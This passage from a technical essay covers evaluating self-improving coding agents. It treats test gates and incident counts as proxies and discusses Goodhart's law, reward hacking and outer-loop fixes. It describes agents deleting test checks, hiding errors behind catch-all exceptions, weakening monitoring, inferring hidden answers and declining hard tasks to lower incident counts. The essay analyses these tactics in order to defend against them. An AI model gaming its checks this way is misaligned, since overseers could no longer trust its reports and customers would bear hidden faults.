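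Wu and Wager's model, though, assumes that good and bad results both arrive and that the delay does not depend on the result. Incidents don't fit that assumption, since only the bad results arrive on their own. An agent could record each change that has caused no incident as a success on its 90th day, but if it records incidents on the day they happen, the bad results arrive first. If one of the first changes fails in week five, the agent's record at that point is one incident and no successes, and its estimate of $q$ jumps to 9.5%. The agent should either hold both kinds of result until day 90 or weight by age from the start.

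Agents may also be able to learn from earlier signs of trouble. Spotify wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would still be playing two months later. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts 60-day listening from the listening so far. The model was fitted to complete histories of older shows, and it updates its prediction and uncertainty with each new day of data. Thompson sampling then draws from these predictions. In a test on Spotify's live system, this did significantly better than a version that did not use the partial histories. The method treats early listening as an imperfect sign of later listening, so it keeps some uncertainty until the 60 days are over.

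A coding agent could use first-day error rates, alerts, support tickets and quick follow-up fixes in the same way. The gain depends on how well these signs predict the final outcome. A listener's first week predicts a good deal about the second month, but the renewal program in Sydney ran normally for five weeks and then made a double charge. Early signs provide almost no information about faults that occur only on a particular date.

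### How large should the penalty be?

The penalty $L$ is measured relative to the value of one good change. If a good change is worth four hours of an engineer's time, an incident with $L=10$ causes losses worth 40 hours of that time in repairs, refunds and lost business. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026), a paper on how agent-written software fails after release, also defines risk as expected loss and suggests estimating it from incident rates and past losses.

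Incidents differ in severity, and this can matter more than their number. Suppose A's three incidents cost 2, 4 and 6 units, while the double charge cost 28. The average over all four is 10, and at $L=10$ B leads by 0.53 to 0.30. If the agent instead gives each strategy the average severity of its own incidents, $L$ becomes 4 for A and 28 for B, and A leads by 0.63 to 0.05. The second calculation rests on a single event. It would be right if writing a test first somehow made faults more expensive, but the likelier reason for the high cost is that the code charges customers' cards. It is safer to let the affected part of the program determine severity, whichever strategy the agent used. A fault in the billing code then costs 28 under A or B, a fault in a page layout costs 2, and the record of each strategy serves only to estimate how often it fails. With $q_j$ as the chance of an incident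 of severity $L_j$, the value becomes

$$V = p\left(1 - \sum_j q_j(1+L_j)\right)$$

This sum stops being useful when one of the possible incidents is very rare and very harmful. Suppose deleting the customer database would be a loss of 10,000 units. None of the 88 shipped changes has done it, but at the usual 95% level that record is compatible with any rate up to about 3.3%. If the rate is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 10 units per change, more than any change is worth. If it is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.1 units and hardly matters. The team would need about 30,000 clean changes to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Until then, the answer is determined by the prior, which is mostly guesswork for an event that has never happened.

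The team can set a hard limit without making that guess. The limit forbids certain actions, or requires a person's approval for them, however good the strategy's record is. Krentsel and colleagues propose requiring explicit approval for any action that is irreversible or visible outside the company, and restricting the agent to reversible work when nobody is available to ask. The team can also build a limit into the program that the agent maintains. If the payment service had rejected a second charge for the same billing period, the Sydney patch would have caused an error message instead of a double charge, whichever strategy produced the patch.

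Limits work less well on ordinary incidents. Suppose the team bars any strategy with more than a 5% chance of having an incident rate above 10%. B's chance is about 1.3%, so it passes, while A's is about 10%, so it fails. But a brand-new strategy that starts from the Beta(1,19) prior has a 13.5% chance of exceeding the limit, so the agent could never try anything new. New strategies need to be tried where failures do little harm. Krentsel and colleagues describe the usual stages: replaying recorded traffic, running the new version alongside the old one without showing users its output, releasing it to a small group, and then widening the release with a tested way to roll it back. A fault that reaches 1% of customers does far less harm than one that reaches everyone, so these stages lower $L$ even if they don't change $q$.

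The choice of zero point also affects what counts as harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the baseline at the value people would get if no agent were deployed. An agent that stays above this baseline but falls short of the best possible result is suboptimal, and an agent that falls below it does harm. Strategy A is suboptimal at $L=10$ and harmful at $L=20$. To define catastrophe, the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, and measures how far the agent has pushed the outcome towards it. By this definition, breaking a vase is harmful but far from catastrophic, while wiping a customer database is much closer to catastrophe because it undoes years of work.

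If the agent can decline tasks, making $L$ very large as a precaution can lead it to decline too many. When declining is worth 0, the agent should attempt a task only if $q$ is below $1/(1+L)$. Suppose an easy bug leads to an incident 1% of the time and a hard bug 8%. At $L=10$ the cut-off is 9.1%, and both are worth attempting. If the team raises $L$ to 50, the cut-off drops to 2% and the agent declines every hard bug. The incident rate falls and the agent's average score may well rise, but the hard bugs remain unfixed. From then on, the agent's estimate of $q$ also comes only from easy bugs.

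The mistake is in pricing an unsolved bug at zero. While nobody fixes the Sydney schedule, customers go on having their renewals processed in the middle of the working day. Let $D$ be the cost of leaving a bug unfixed, or of handing it to a person, and charge it whenever the agent declines a task or fails the gates. The agent should then attempt a task if

$$q < \frac{1+D}{1+L}$$

With $D=0.5$ and $L=10$, the cut-off is 13.6%. The team should also score the agent on every task it was offered, since averaging only the tasks it chose to attempt rewards it for choosing easy ones. Krentsel and colleagues similarly recommend measuring productivity over the complete workflow, not just the agent's part. Incident counts are a proxy, and an agent under pressure to lower them might do so without making the software safer.

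### When several changes precede one incident

These estimates all assume that the team knows which change caused each incident. Suppose one of A's three incidents followed a release containing one change made with A and one made with B, and the team blamed A's change without looking closely. Here is how the values at $L=10$ depend on that decision.

| Who gets the incident | Incidents for A | Incidents for B | Value of A | Value of B |
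|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Half each | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Reassigning one incident reverses the order. With so few incidents, the agent can learn more from an hour spent tracing them to their causes than from another month of gate results.

The most recent change is often not the one that caused an incident. The double charge in Sydney was set off by the clocks going back, so any release in the day or so before it was there by coincidence. It is more reliable to recreate the failing condition and find out which versions of the program fail under it. An engineer sets a test clock to that night in Sydney, runs the renewals on the version halfway between the last one known to work and the current one, and repeats this on whichever half contains the first failure. Nine runs are enough to search 350 changes, provided that the fault stayed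 in the program once it had entered.

Sometimes two changes cause an incident together. Suppose the payment service used to reject a second charge on the same day, and a later change removed that check. Undoing either the schedule patch or the removal of the check would have prevented the incident, so this test gives each change full blame, and recording both would count one incident twice. Adding half an incident to each strategy's count keeps the total right. The agent can also split an incident when its cause remains uncertain. If there is a 70% probability that a change made with strategy A caused it and a 30% probability that a change made with strategy B did, the agent can add 0.7 to A's count and 0.3 to B's.

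Some incidents are never traced. If this happens equally often for both strategies, both estimates of $q$ are too low by the same factor, and the team can correct for it by multiplying the weights in the age table by the share of incidents it traces. Unequal tracing is a worse problem because it biases the comparison between the strategies. B leaves behind a test that records what each change was meant to do, which probably makes its faults easier to trace, so the team would count a larger share of B's incidents than of A's.

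Even a correct trace doesn't show whether the strategy was at fault. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish false acceptance, where a gate approves a change that would fail its users under some real condition, from misbehaviour after release. The Sydney patch was a false acceptance from the day it was merged, although it did nothing wrong for five weeks. A program can also misbehave without having been falsely accepted, as in their example of one that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it too little memory. No way of writing that program would have prevented the failure, so it is poor evidence against the strategy behind it.

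When the gate let a fault through, they distinguish three diagnoses. The code may violate a stated requirement under conditions the tests were meant to cover, which calls for fixing the code and adding a check. The stated requirements may allow something that users reject, or the test environment may differ from the real one. The double charge belongs mainly to the third category, because no test environment included a night when 2:30 occurred twice. Any strategy that relied on those tests could have produced the same fault.

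The agent should still count such an incident, because $q$ should describe what happens when it uses B with the current gates. Once the team adds a test for the repeated hour, this fault cannot get through again, and counting the old incident in full would overstate B's future risk. The team should then reduce the incident's weight, much as it would reduce old gate counts after a model upgrade. Krentsel and colleagues suggest storing each lesson with its diagnosis, evidence, scope and a condition for reviewing it. Their example is a rule that doubles a timeout because another service is slow. The team should delete that rule once the service is fast again.

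### When gate results are enough

Waiting 90 days for incidents takes time, and tracing them takes a lot of work. The agent could skip both if gate results alone were enough to rank strategies. Medical statisticians have studied whether an early measurement can replace a slow one since the 1980s, because a cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, while a tumour shrinks or grows within months. They call the early measurement a surrogate endpoint.

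Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gives a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate if a test for a difference between the treatments on that measurement is also a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. For this he requires that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. The surrogate must also have some bearing on the outcome in the first place. With $K$ for the strategy, $G$ for the gate result and $I$ for an incident, the condition is

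$$P(I \mid G, K) = P(I \mid G)$$

A change that fails the gates never ships, so it causes no incident under either strategy. For a change that passes, the condition is $q_A = q_B$. If it holds, the factor $1-q(1+L)$ is the same for both strategies, and the one with the higher pass rate is better, provided shipping is worthwhile at all. If it doesn't hold, the strategy with the higher pass rate may or may not be better, as the values at $L=1$ and $L=10$ showed. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's working criteria match Prentice's own definition only when both measurements are binary, as they are here, since a change passes or fails and an incident happens or does not. Molenberghs adds that the criteria are hard to verify.

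Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding the condition is. Researchers might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths so they can judge screening sooner. The definition of "advanced" then has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they had been screened, and these requirements conflict. He also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may work for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but not for two that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a test suite might correctly rank two ways of prompting a model and still fail to do so for A and B.

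The raw incident rates among shipped changes are 6.5% for A and 2.4% for B. If the strategy made no difference and the four incidents fell at random among the 88 changes, A would have three or more of them 34% of the time. The data are consistent with the surrogate condition but fall far short of confirming it. The team would need about 860 shipped changes per strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 6.1% and 3.2%.

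The comparison also has to account for how hard the bugs were. A shipped 39 easy fixes and 7 hard ones, and B shipped 10 easy and 32 hard. If, under either strategy, an easy fix leads to an incident 1% of the time and a hard one 8%, we would expect about one incident from A and between two and three from B. In fact, A had three and B had one. So if hard bugs do cause more incidents, the raw rates understate B's advantage.

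Random assignment would give both strategies a similar mix of bugs before the gate, but not after it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways in which the surrogate condition can fail. The treatment may affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate, as when a minimal patch makes the code harder to maintain without affecting any test. Alternatively, a hidden factor, such as a bug's difficulty, may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. With equal numbers of easy and hard bugs, B gets 80% of the hard ones through the gates and A only 70%, so B's shipped changes include slightly more hard fixes. At the incident rates assumed above, B's overall incident rate would be 4.1% and A's 3.9%, although neither strategy makes any single bug riskier. The gap is small, but it would grow if one strategy were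 much better at getting hard bugs past the gates.

A pass or fail is a crude summary of what the gates produce, and a fuller record could come closer to meeting the condition. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. It uses an experiment that records the treatment and the early measurements, and an older data set that records the early measurements and the late outcome. The older data set supplies the expected outcome for each pattern of early results, and the experiment shows how the treatment changes those patterns.

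A team could do this with its history of merges. Suppose past changes led to incidents 2% of the time when tests covered every changed line and 7% of the time when they did not. In a new trial, tests fully cover 90% of B's changes and 20% of A's. The index predicts an incident rate of $0.9\times2\%+0.1\times7\%=2.5\%$ for B and 6.0% for A, and the team can calculate both rates on the day the trial ends.

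Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters using records from three other sites. The predictions came close to the effects measured over nine years, and their standard errors were 35% smaller. The method needs three assumptions. Assignment in the experiment must be as good as random, given what the researcher knows about each case. The early measurements must satisfy the surrogate condition. The link between early measurements and outcome must be the same in both sets of data. The surrogate condition can't be tested if no case in the data includes treatment, early measurements and outcome together.

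The third assumption is a weak point for coding agents. People may have written most of the tests in the older record, and full coverage may have been a sign of a careful engineer. Full coverage could mean less when an agent writes the test and the patch together. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses the assumption about a hidden factor by extending the method to cases where something unobserved influences both the early measurements and the outcome.

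Online platforms have extensive experience using early results in place of late ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from companies that run thousands of experiments a year. The participants largely agreed that changes that help in the short run seldom harm in the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, most activity measures were higher after a month, but activity was lower after two years.

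That 95% does not apply to gates. The platforms mostly compared a measurement with a later version of itself, such as visits in the first week with visits in the second month, but a test result is not an early count of incidents. The workshop's exceptions also resemble the coding case more than its rule does, because they involve quality that people notice only over time.

The participants advised running at least a few long experiments, because without them nobody can tell whether a surrogate works. Sigerson and colleagues add that the long experiments a company already has are a biased sample, since teams stop the ones that look bad early. A coding agent's data has the same bias if the agent drops a strategy after a week of poor gate results, because that strategy never builds up a 90-day record. Assigning some tasks by coin toss and following them for the full 90 days avoids this, but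 it takes too long in one repository. At ten tasks a day, with one in ten assigned by coin toss, collecting 860 shipped changes for each strategy would take about eight years. A company that pooled 20 such repositories could collect them in just over 100 working days, plus the 90 days of waiting.

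## Why optimising a gate can lead away from the goal

Prentice's surrogate condition applies to treatments that stay the same during a study. A drug does not adjust itself to shrink the tumour on the scan without helping the patient. But a self-improving agent keeps and builds on the changes that raise its pass rate, so its later strategies may pass the gates for different reasons than its earlier ones did. A gate that ranked strategies correctly at the start can rank them poorly after months of selection.

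This is a case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this, often together.

### Four ways a gate and its goal come apart

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error, so it affects every inexact measure. If the agent tries 20 versions of a prompt on ten bugs each and keeps the version with the most passes, the winner is probably both better than average and tested on easier bugs than the others. Its pass rate will therefore tend to drop on the next ten.

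In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the agent into a range where the old relationship between the gate's measure and the goal no longer holds. In a team's past work, shorter patches may have caused fewer incidents because a reviewer can check 50 lines more carefully than 400. If the team adds a gate that favours short patches, the agent may submit a five-line patch that leaves out the error handling. The relationship held for the patches that people used to write, but nobody had data on patches this short. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

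Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks a correlation. Engineers who test every line tend to be careful in other ways, so full test coverage may correlate with few incidents even if the coverage itself prevents hardly any. If the team requires full coverage, the agent can meet the requirement with tests that run each line but check nothing, which makes the code no safer. The surrogate index would then be wrong too, because it predicted fewer incidents for strategy B from B's coverage.

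Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, perhaps a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. A coding agent rewarded for each failing test it repairs could likewise break tests to repair them. If it can edit the test files, it could also delete the checks. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because if a random modification removes a check and the pass rate goes up, the selection step keeps the modification.

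### Picking the best of 100 strategies

Suppose the agent tries 100 strategies whose true quality $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each gate score is the quality plus an independent error $Z$ with the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy scores about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality behind a score $\hat{x}$, which simplifies here to

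$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.8.

The agent has still gained a good deal, because an average strategy has quality 0 and even a perfect gate would have found a strategy of only about 2.5. But it would be a mistake to treat the score of 3.5 as the strategy's true quality. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the form of Goodhart that seems easiest to beat with "just use Bayes!", which here means halving every score. The Beta prior on the agent's pass counts similarly corrects for luck in a short record, but it cannot correct an error that recurs in every run, such as a test suite that never includes the repeated hour in Sydney.

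With 1,000 strategies, the best score rises to about 4.6 and the expected quality of the strategy that earned it rises to 2.3, so the overstatement grows from 1.8 to 2.3. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls this overstatement from selection the "overfitting tax". In an evolutionary search, it depends on the total number of candidates scored, so spreading them over more rounds need not reduce it.

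More search still improves quality in this example, but only because the errors are normally distributed, which makes large ones extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak Goodhart effect for normal errors. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, very large errors are more common than very high quality, and the top scores correlate negatively with quality.

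A rare loophole is a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose one strategy in 1,000 stops the tests from running properly. This adds 10 to its score and is unrelated to its quality.

| Strategies tried | Chance that at least one has the loophole | Winner's expected quality without loopholes | Winner's expected quality with loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
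| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Trying 1,000 strategies now gives a worse result than trying 100. This doesn't show in the gate scores, because the winning score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in 2022 on language models of the GPT-3 generation. They treated one large reward model, which scores answers, as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then selected answers by the imitation's scores. When they kept the best of $n$ answers, the true score followed

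$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. They pointed out that independent normal error cannot produce the fall, so another mechanism must have been at work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the closely related curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also describes training methods with no separate reward model.

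Later work asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an attainable gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the imitation and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond a certain point, further search is useless without more feedback, and more feedback helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by about 40%. In their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score followed this curve closely. A large model supplied the judgements and the task was choosing among written answers, so the numbers do not transfer to test suites.

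### What a pass is worth after gaming

Gaming a gate also damages the gate as a source of evidence. Suppose half of an agent's changes are good, meaning that they work for their users, and the gate passes 95% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. After a pass, the probability that a change is good is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.20} = 0.83$$

Now suppose selection has produced an agent whose bad changes pass 90% of the time. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.95/1.85, or 51%, that a passing change is good. A pass is now almost worthless as evidence, since the probability was 50% without it. A failure is also weaker evidence, because it lowers the probability only to 33%, compared with 6% before.

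The agent's pass rate has climbed from 57.5% to 92.5%, but it writes as many bad changes as before. Of every 100 changes it attempts, 45 bad ones now ship instead of 10. If gaming the gate is one of several strategies available to the agent, Thompson sampling on gate results will eventually select it for nearly every task.

The ratio of the two pass rates measures how strong the evidence is. It was 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and it is now 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. The ratios of independent gates multiply, so the team would need 29 independent weakened gates to match the evidence from the one original gate.

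A team that still assumes the gate passes only 20% of faulty changes will keep treating each passing change as 83% likely to be good. Testing the gate with planted faults may not reveal the problem, because the gate can still catch 80% of those while missing the faults the agent has learned to write. Examining a random sample of the agent's own passing changes works better. In a sample of 40, about 33 should be good if the old rates still hold, but only about 20 if the new rates apply.

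### When a gate is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of a proxy that can mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$, which here is a way of choosing and carrying out strategies, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be its value by the proxy. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

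$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true value. Moving from strategy B to strategy A does this when an incident cancels out the value of ten good changes, because A passes more gates but its true value is 0.30, compared with 0.53 for B. If an incident cancels out only one good change, A leads on both the proxy and the true value, and the pair is unhackable.

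Even if a gate ranks individual strategies correctly, optimising it can still lead to a worse result when the agent can mix strategies. Suppose strategies X, Y and Z pass the gate 80%, 90% and 95% of the time and have true values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The gate ranks all three correctly. An agent that chooses between X and Z by coin toss passes 87.5% of the time and has a true value of 0.55. Switching from the coin toss to Y would raise its pass rate to 90% but lower its true value to 0.3.

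Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the set of policies allows every small adjustment to the agent's choice probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the true value does, or if one of the two measures is constant and so gives no guidance. If the set is instead a finite list in which at least two policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that gives some guidance without ranking the policies exactly as the true value does. This is a reason to have an agent choose from a fixed list of strategies rather than write new ones, but the theorem does not show that a given test suite is such a proxy.

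Adding gates can help or hurt. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the robot will never prefer a worse outcome, even though the kitchen is still missing. But if the owner then adds the kitchen with a reward of 3, the robot will prefer cleaning the kitchen alone to cleaning both other rooms, and the proxy is hackable again. In a combined score for code, a style check with too much weight could have the same effect. Gates that a change must all pass do not have weights, but each can reject good work as well as bad.

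Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if the agent would never find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the policy the agent started from. Suppose the agent began by using A and B equally often, which is worth 0.42 per task if one incident cancels out ten good changes. If selection on gates leads it to use A every time, the value falls to 0.30, so it has hacked the gate.

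A team can test whether optimisation has made an agent worse than the original by freezing a copy of the original, giving it a random share of the tasks and comparing production outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that optimising its repaired reward function cannot make an agent worse than its starting policy. The agent could still miss most of the improvement available.

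### Revising the gate from outside

Krentsel and colleagues explain where a gate's errors come from. In what they call the inner loop, an agent revises a program $P$ until an evaluator $E$ accepts it against written requirements $R$, under a model $M$ of the environment in which the program will run:

$$E(P,R,M) = \text{pass}$$

Only $P$ changes. The requirement gap is the difference between $R$ and what the people responsible for the program actually want. The model gap is the difference between $M$ and the world. The evaluation gap occurs when $E$ accepts a program that breaks $R$ in a situation $M$ includes, usually because no test covers it. A sound formal proof can close the evaluation gap, but it does not address a requirement nobody wrote down or a situation $M$ leaves out.

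One of Krentsel and colleagues' examples shows both outer gaps. They asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent reported about six times the throughput, and its program passed every correctness test. But the benchmark generated predictable values, so the program could recreate each one when asked instead of storing it. The requirements had not stated that the store must keep whatever its clients supply, and the benchmark's values were unlike real ones.

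Extra reviewers may not catch such a program if they all work from the same requirements and test data. In the earlier calculation, a second gate multiplies the strength of the evidence only if its errors are independent of the first gate's, so a reviewer that makes exactly the same mistakes as the tests adds no evidence.

Their remedy is an outer loop that uses evidence from deployment to change the requirements, the model or the evaluator. After the double charge in Sydney, the team would first preserve the logs and clock settings needed to reproduce it. It would then decide what was at fault, here mainly the test environment. It would add the repeated hour to that environment, write a requirement that no subscription be charged twice for the same period, and have the agent revise its patch until it passes the new checks. Finally, it would release the patch to a few customers, with a stated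 condition for stopping the release and a tested way to roll it back.

The incident therefore raises the estimated incident rate of strategy B and changes the gate for every strategy. After a large revision of the gate, the agent should give old pass counts less weight, as it would after a model upgrade, because they come from the old gate.

Krentsel and colleagues claim that, for open and changing systems, nobody can certify that either outer gap is closed. People recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it, and they discover some of what they want only by using the program. Reasoning within a model of the environment cannot establish what the model leaves out, and a more detailed model has the same limit. Bounded problems are exceptions. An 8-bit adder has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so engineers can check that it adds every pair correctly, though not that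 it stays within a temperature limit.

A narrow property of the renewal program is a harder test of the claim. Suppose the payment service applies the limit described earlier and rejects any second charge to a customer for the same billing period. The team no longer has to foresee what clocks might do. But a customer who buys a second subscription for her daughter now gets an error message, because the rule is not quite what the company wanted. The rule also works only if the service still applies it while switching to a backup server. This design removes one large source of error but leaves two smaller ones, which supports the claim.

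The claim is about guarantees, however, and a team can often manage with an upper bound on the incident rate. As with the risk of a deleted database, a long run of changes without incidents provides such a bound, but only for the conditions of that period. The framework's practical value depends on how quickly the outer loop lowers the incident rate, which Krentsel and colleagues do not measure, as they argue from cases.

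### Incident counts are a proxy too

If gates are unreliable when used for selection, the team might select on production incidents instead. An incident count is closer to the goal, but people and programs still produce it. Manheim and Garrabrant cite Campbell's law: the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

An agent could lower its incident count by hiding errors. If a patch catches every exception and returns a default value, the program no longer crashes and no alert goes off, but some customers get wrong bills. Suppose this practice keeps half of strategy A's incidents out of the records. A's estimated incident rate falls from 6.1% to 3.0%, just below B's 3.2%. If each incident cancels out ten good changes, A's apparent value doubles from 0.30 to 0.60, above B's 0.53. Its real value has probably fallen, because a hidden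 fault does harm for longer.

The agent could also weaken the monitoring, for instance by raising an alert threshold or removing a log message during a clean-up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes tampering with tests, logs and other channels of observation as "environment-level" exploitation, which it associates with coding agents and other systems that use tools. Even without tampering, the agent can lower the incident count by avoiding risky work, if the bugs it declines don't count against it. People may also distort the count, because an engineer whose team has a target for incidents has a reason to record a borderline case as a minor defect.

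Incidents have one advantage over gates, which is that incident reports arrive too slowly for an agent to optimise against them by trial and error. With a test suite, an agent can run the tests hundreds of times in a day and adjust its patch after each result. The advantage shrinks if the team trains a fast model to predict incidents and lets the agent optimise against its predictions.

### Hidden tests, less selection and independent records

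A held-out test, which the agent neither sees nor is selected on, can be used to measure the winner again. In the example with 100 strategies, the winning score of 3.5 is made up of about 1.8 from quality and 1.8 from error, with the difference due to rounding. If the held-out test's errors are independent of the gate's, the winner will score about 1.8 on it, and the drop will show that the gate score was too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner will score about 2.7. Tests written by the same people for the same environment share many errors, so a good held-out score can still be misleading.

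Akhbari reports two problems of this kind from an automated system for alignment research. Its agents found shortcuts in the data, such as choosing the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem, that worked equally well on the held-out data. They also worked out hidden answers by submitting both possibilities and comparing the scores. A test is held out only if its results stay hidden during the search. AIRA₂, a system that automates machine-learning experiments, divides its data into one part for training, one for selection and one that neither the agents nor the search can consult until the run ends. The test becomes less independent each time a team lets the final score influence its next choice.

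Another remedy is to select less. In the loophole example, stopping at 100 strategies gives an expected quality of 1.6, against 1.0 at 1,000. The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the number of candidates worth ranking should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant feedback. A common alternative is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early and gave no better true score at a given distance from that point, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Selecting less also gives up real improvements, and the team cannot tell from gate scores alone where true quality peaks.

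Neither hidden tests nor early stopping narrows the requirement and model gaps. Narrowing them requires evidence from outside the loop that the agent cannot edit. Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access a task needs. They also recommend independent monitoring, because monitors written from the same requirements as the program may share its omissions. Even with these measures, revising a gate may not be enough. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators and models trained against each other often come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

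With two independent sources, the team can also estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose the monitoring system recorded 12 faults and customers reported 10, with six faults on both lists. Monitoring caught six of the ten that customers noticed, or 60%. If it caught 60% of all faults, there were 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so both sources missed four. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same faults. For example, a small billing error might trigger no alert and go unnoticed by customers who don't check their bills. The company's bank keeps its own record of every charge, which no coding agent can change. Comparing that record every night with the list of subscriptions would have shown the double charge in Sydney the next morning, even though nobody had thought of the repeated hour.

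## Experiments in which agents are selected by test scores

Selecting agents by test score can improve them, but it can also raise their scores without making them better. Researchers have begun to measure how much selection helps and what its downsides are. Some experiments test a controller, a small program that chooses the agent's next step or the helpers it works with. Others let an agent rewrite its own harness and build on the versions that score well on a benchmark.

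### Choosing helpers for a team

When an agent fixes a bug alone, everything it read while searching the repository stays in its context during the edit, where most of it is useless. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between an orchestrator, which plans, and sub-agents, each with a prompt for one kind of job, such as locating the faulty code. The useful sub-agents aren't known in advance, so *BOAD* treats each candidate as an option in a bandit problem.

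In each round, the search picks three sub-agents, a language model writes an orchestrator prompt for that team, and the team attempts 12 issues from SWE-bench Verified, one per repository. Now and then the model adds a new candidate to the pool. The search picks by an upper confidence bound, which does the same job as Thompson sampling without random draws. In round $t$, a sub-agent that has already been in $n$ teams gets the score

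$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its average result so far, and the three highest scores form the next team. The second term is a bonus for options with little evidence. In round 20, a sub-agent that averages 0.80 over ten rounds is level with one that averages 0.48 over five. The whole search lasts only 20 rounds, so weak candidates still get a good many trials.

A language model reads each run afterwards and judges whether each sub-agent helped, even if the team failed to fix the bug. If sub-agents were scored by their team's success, a useless one that often worked with a good one would get credit for the good one's work. Xu and colleagues compared this method with ranking sub-agents by success rate. The two sub-agents that the judge ranked highest solved 20.0% of 300 issues from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark of recent issues, while the two with the best success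 rates solved 15.3%. For teams of three, the figures were 16.3% and 11.3%. Each gap is only 14 or 15 issues, but both favor the judge's rankings.

The same model solved 12.3% of those issues as a single agent, 14.0% with sub-agents designed by people, and 17.0% after an evolutionary search over whole teams with the same number of trial runs. BOAD's search took about 12 hours on a machine with 56 processor cores, plus a GPU server for the model.

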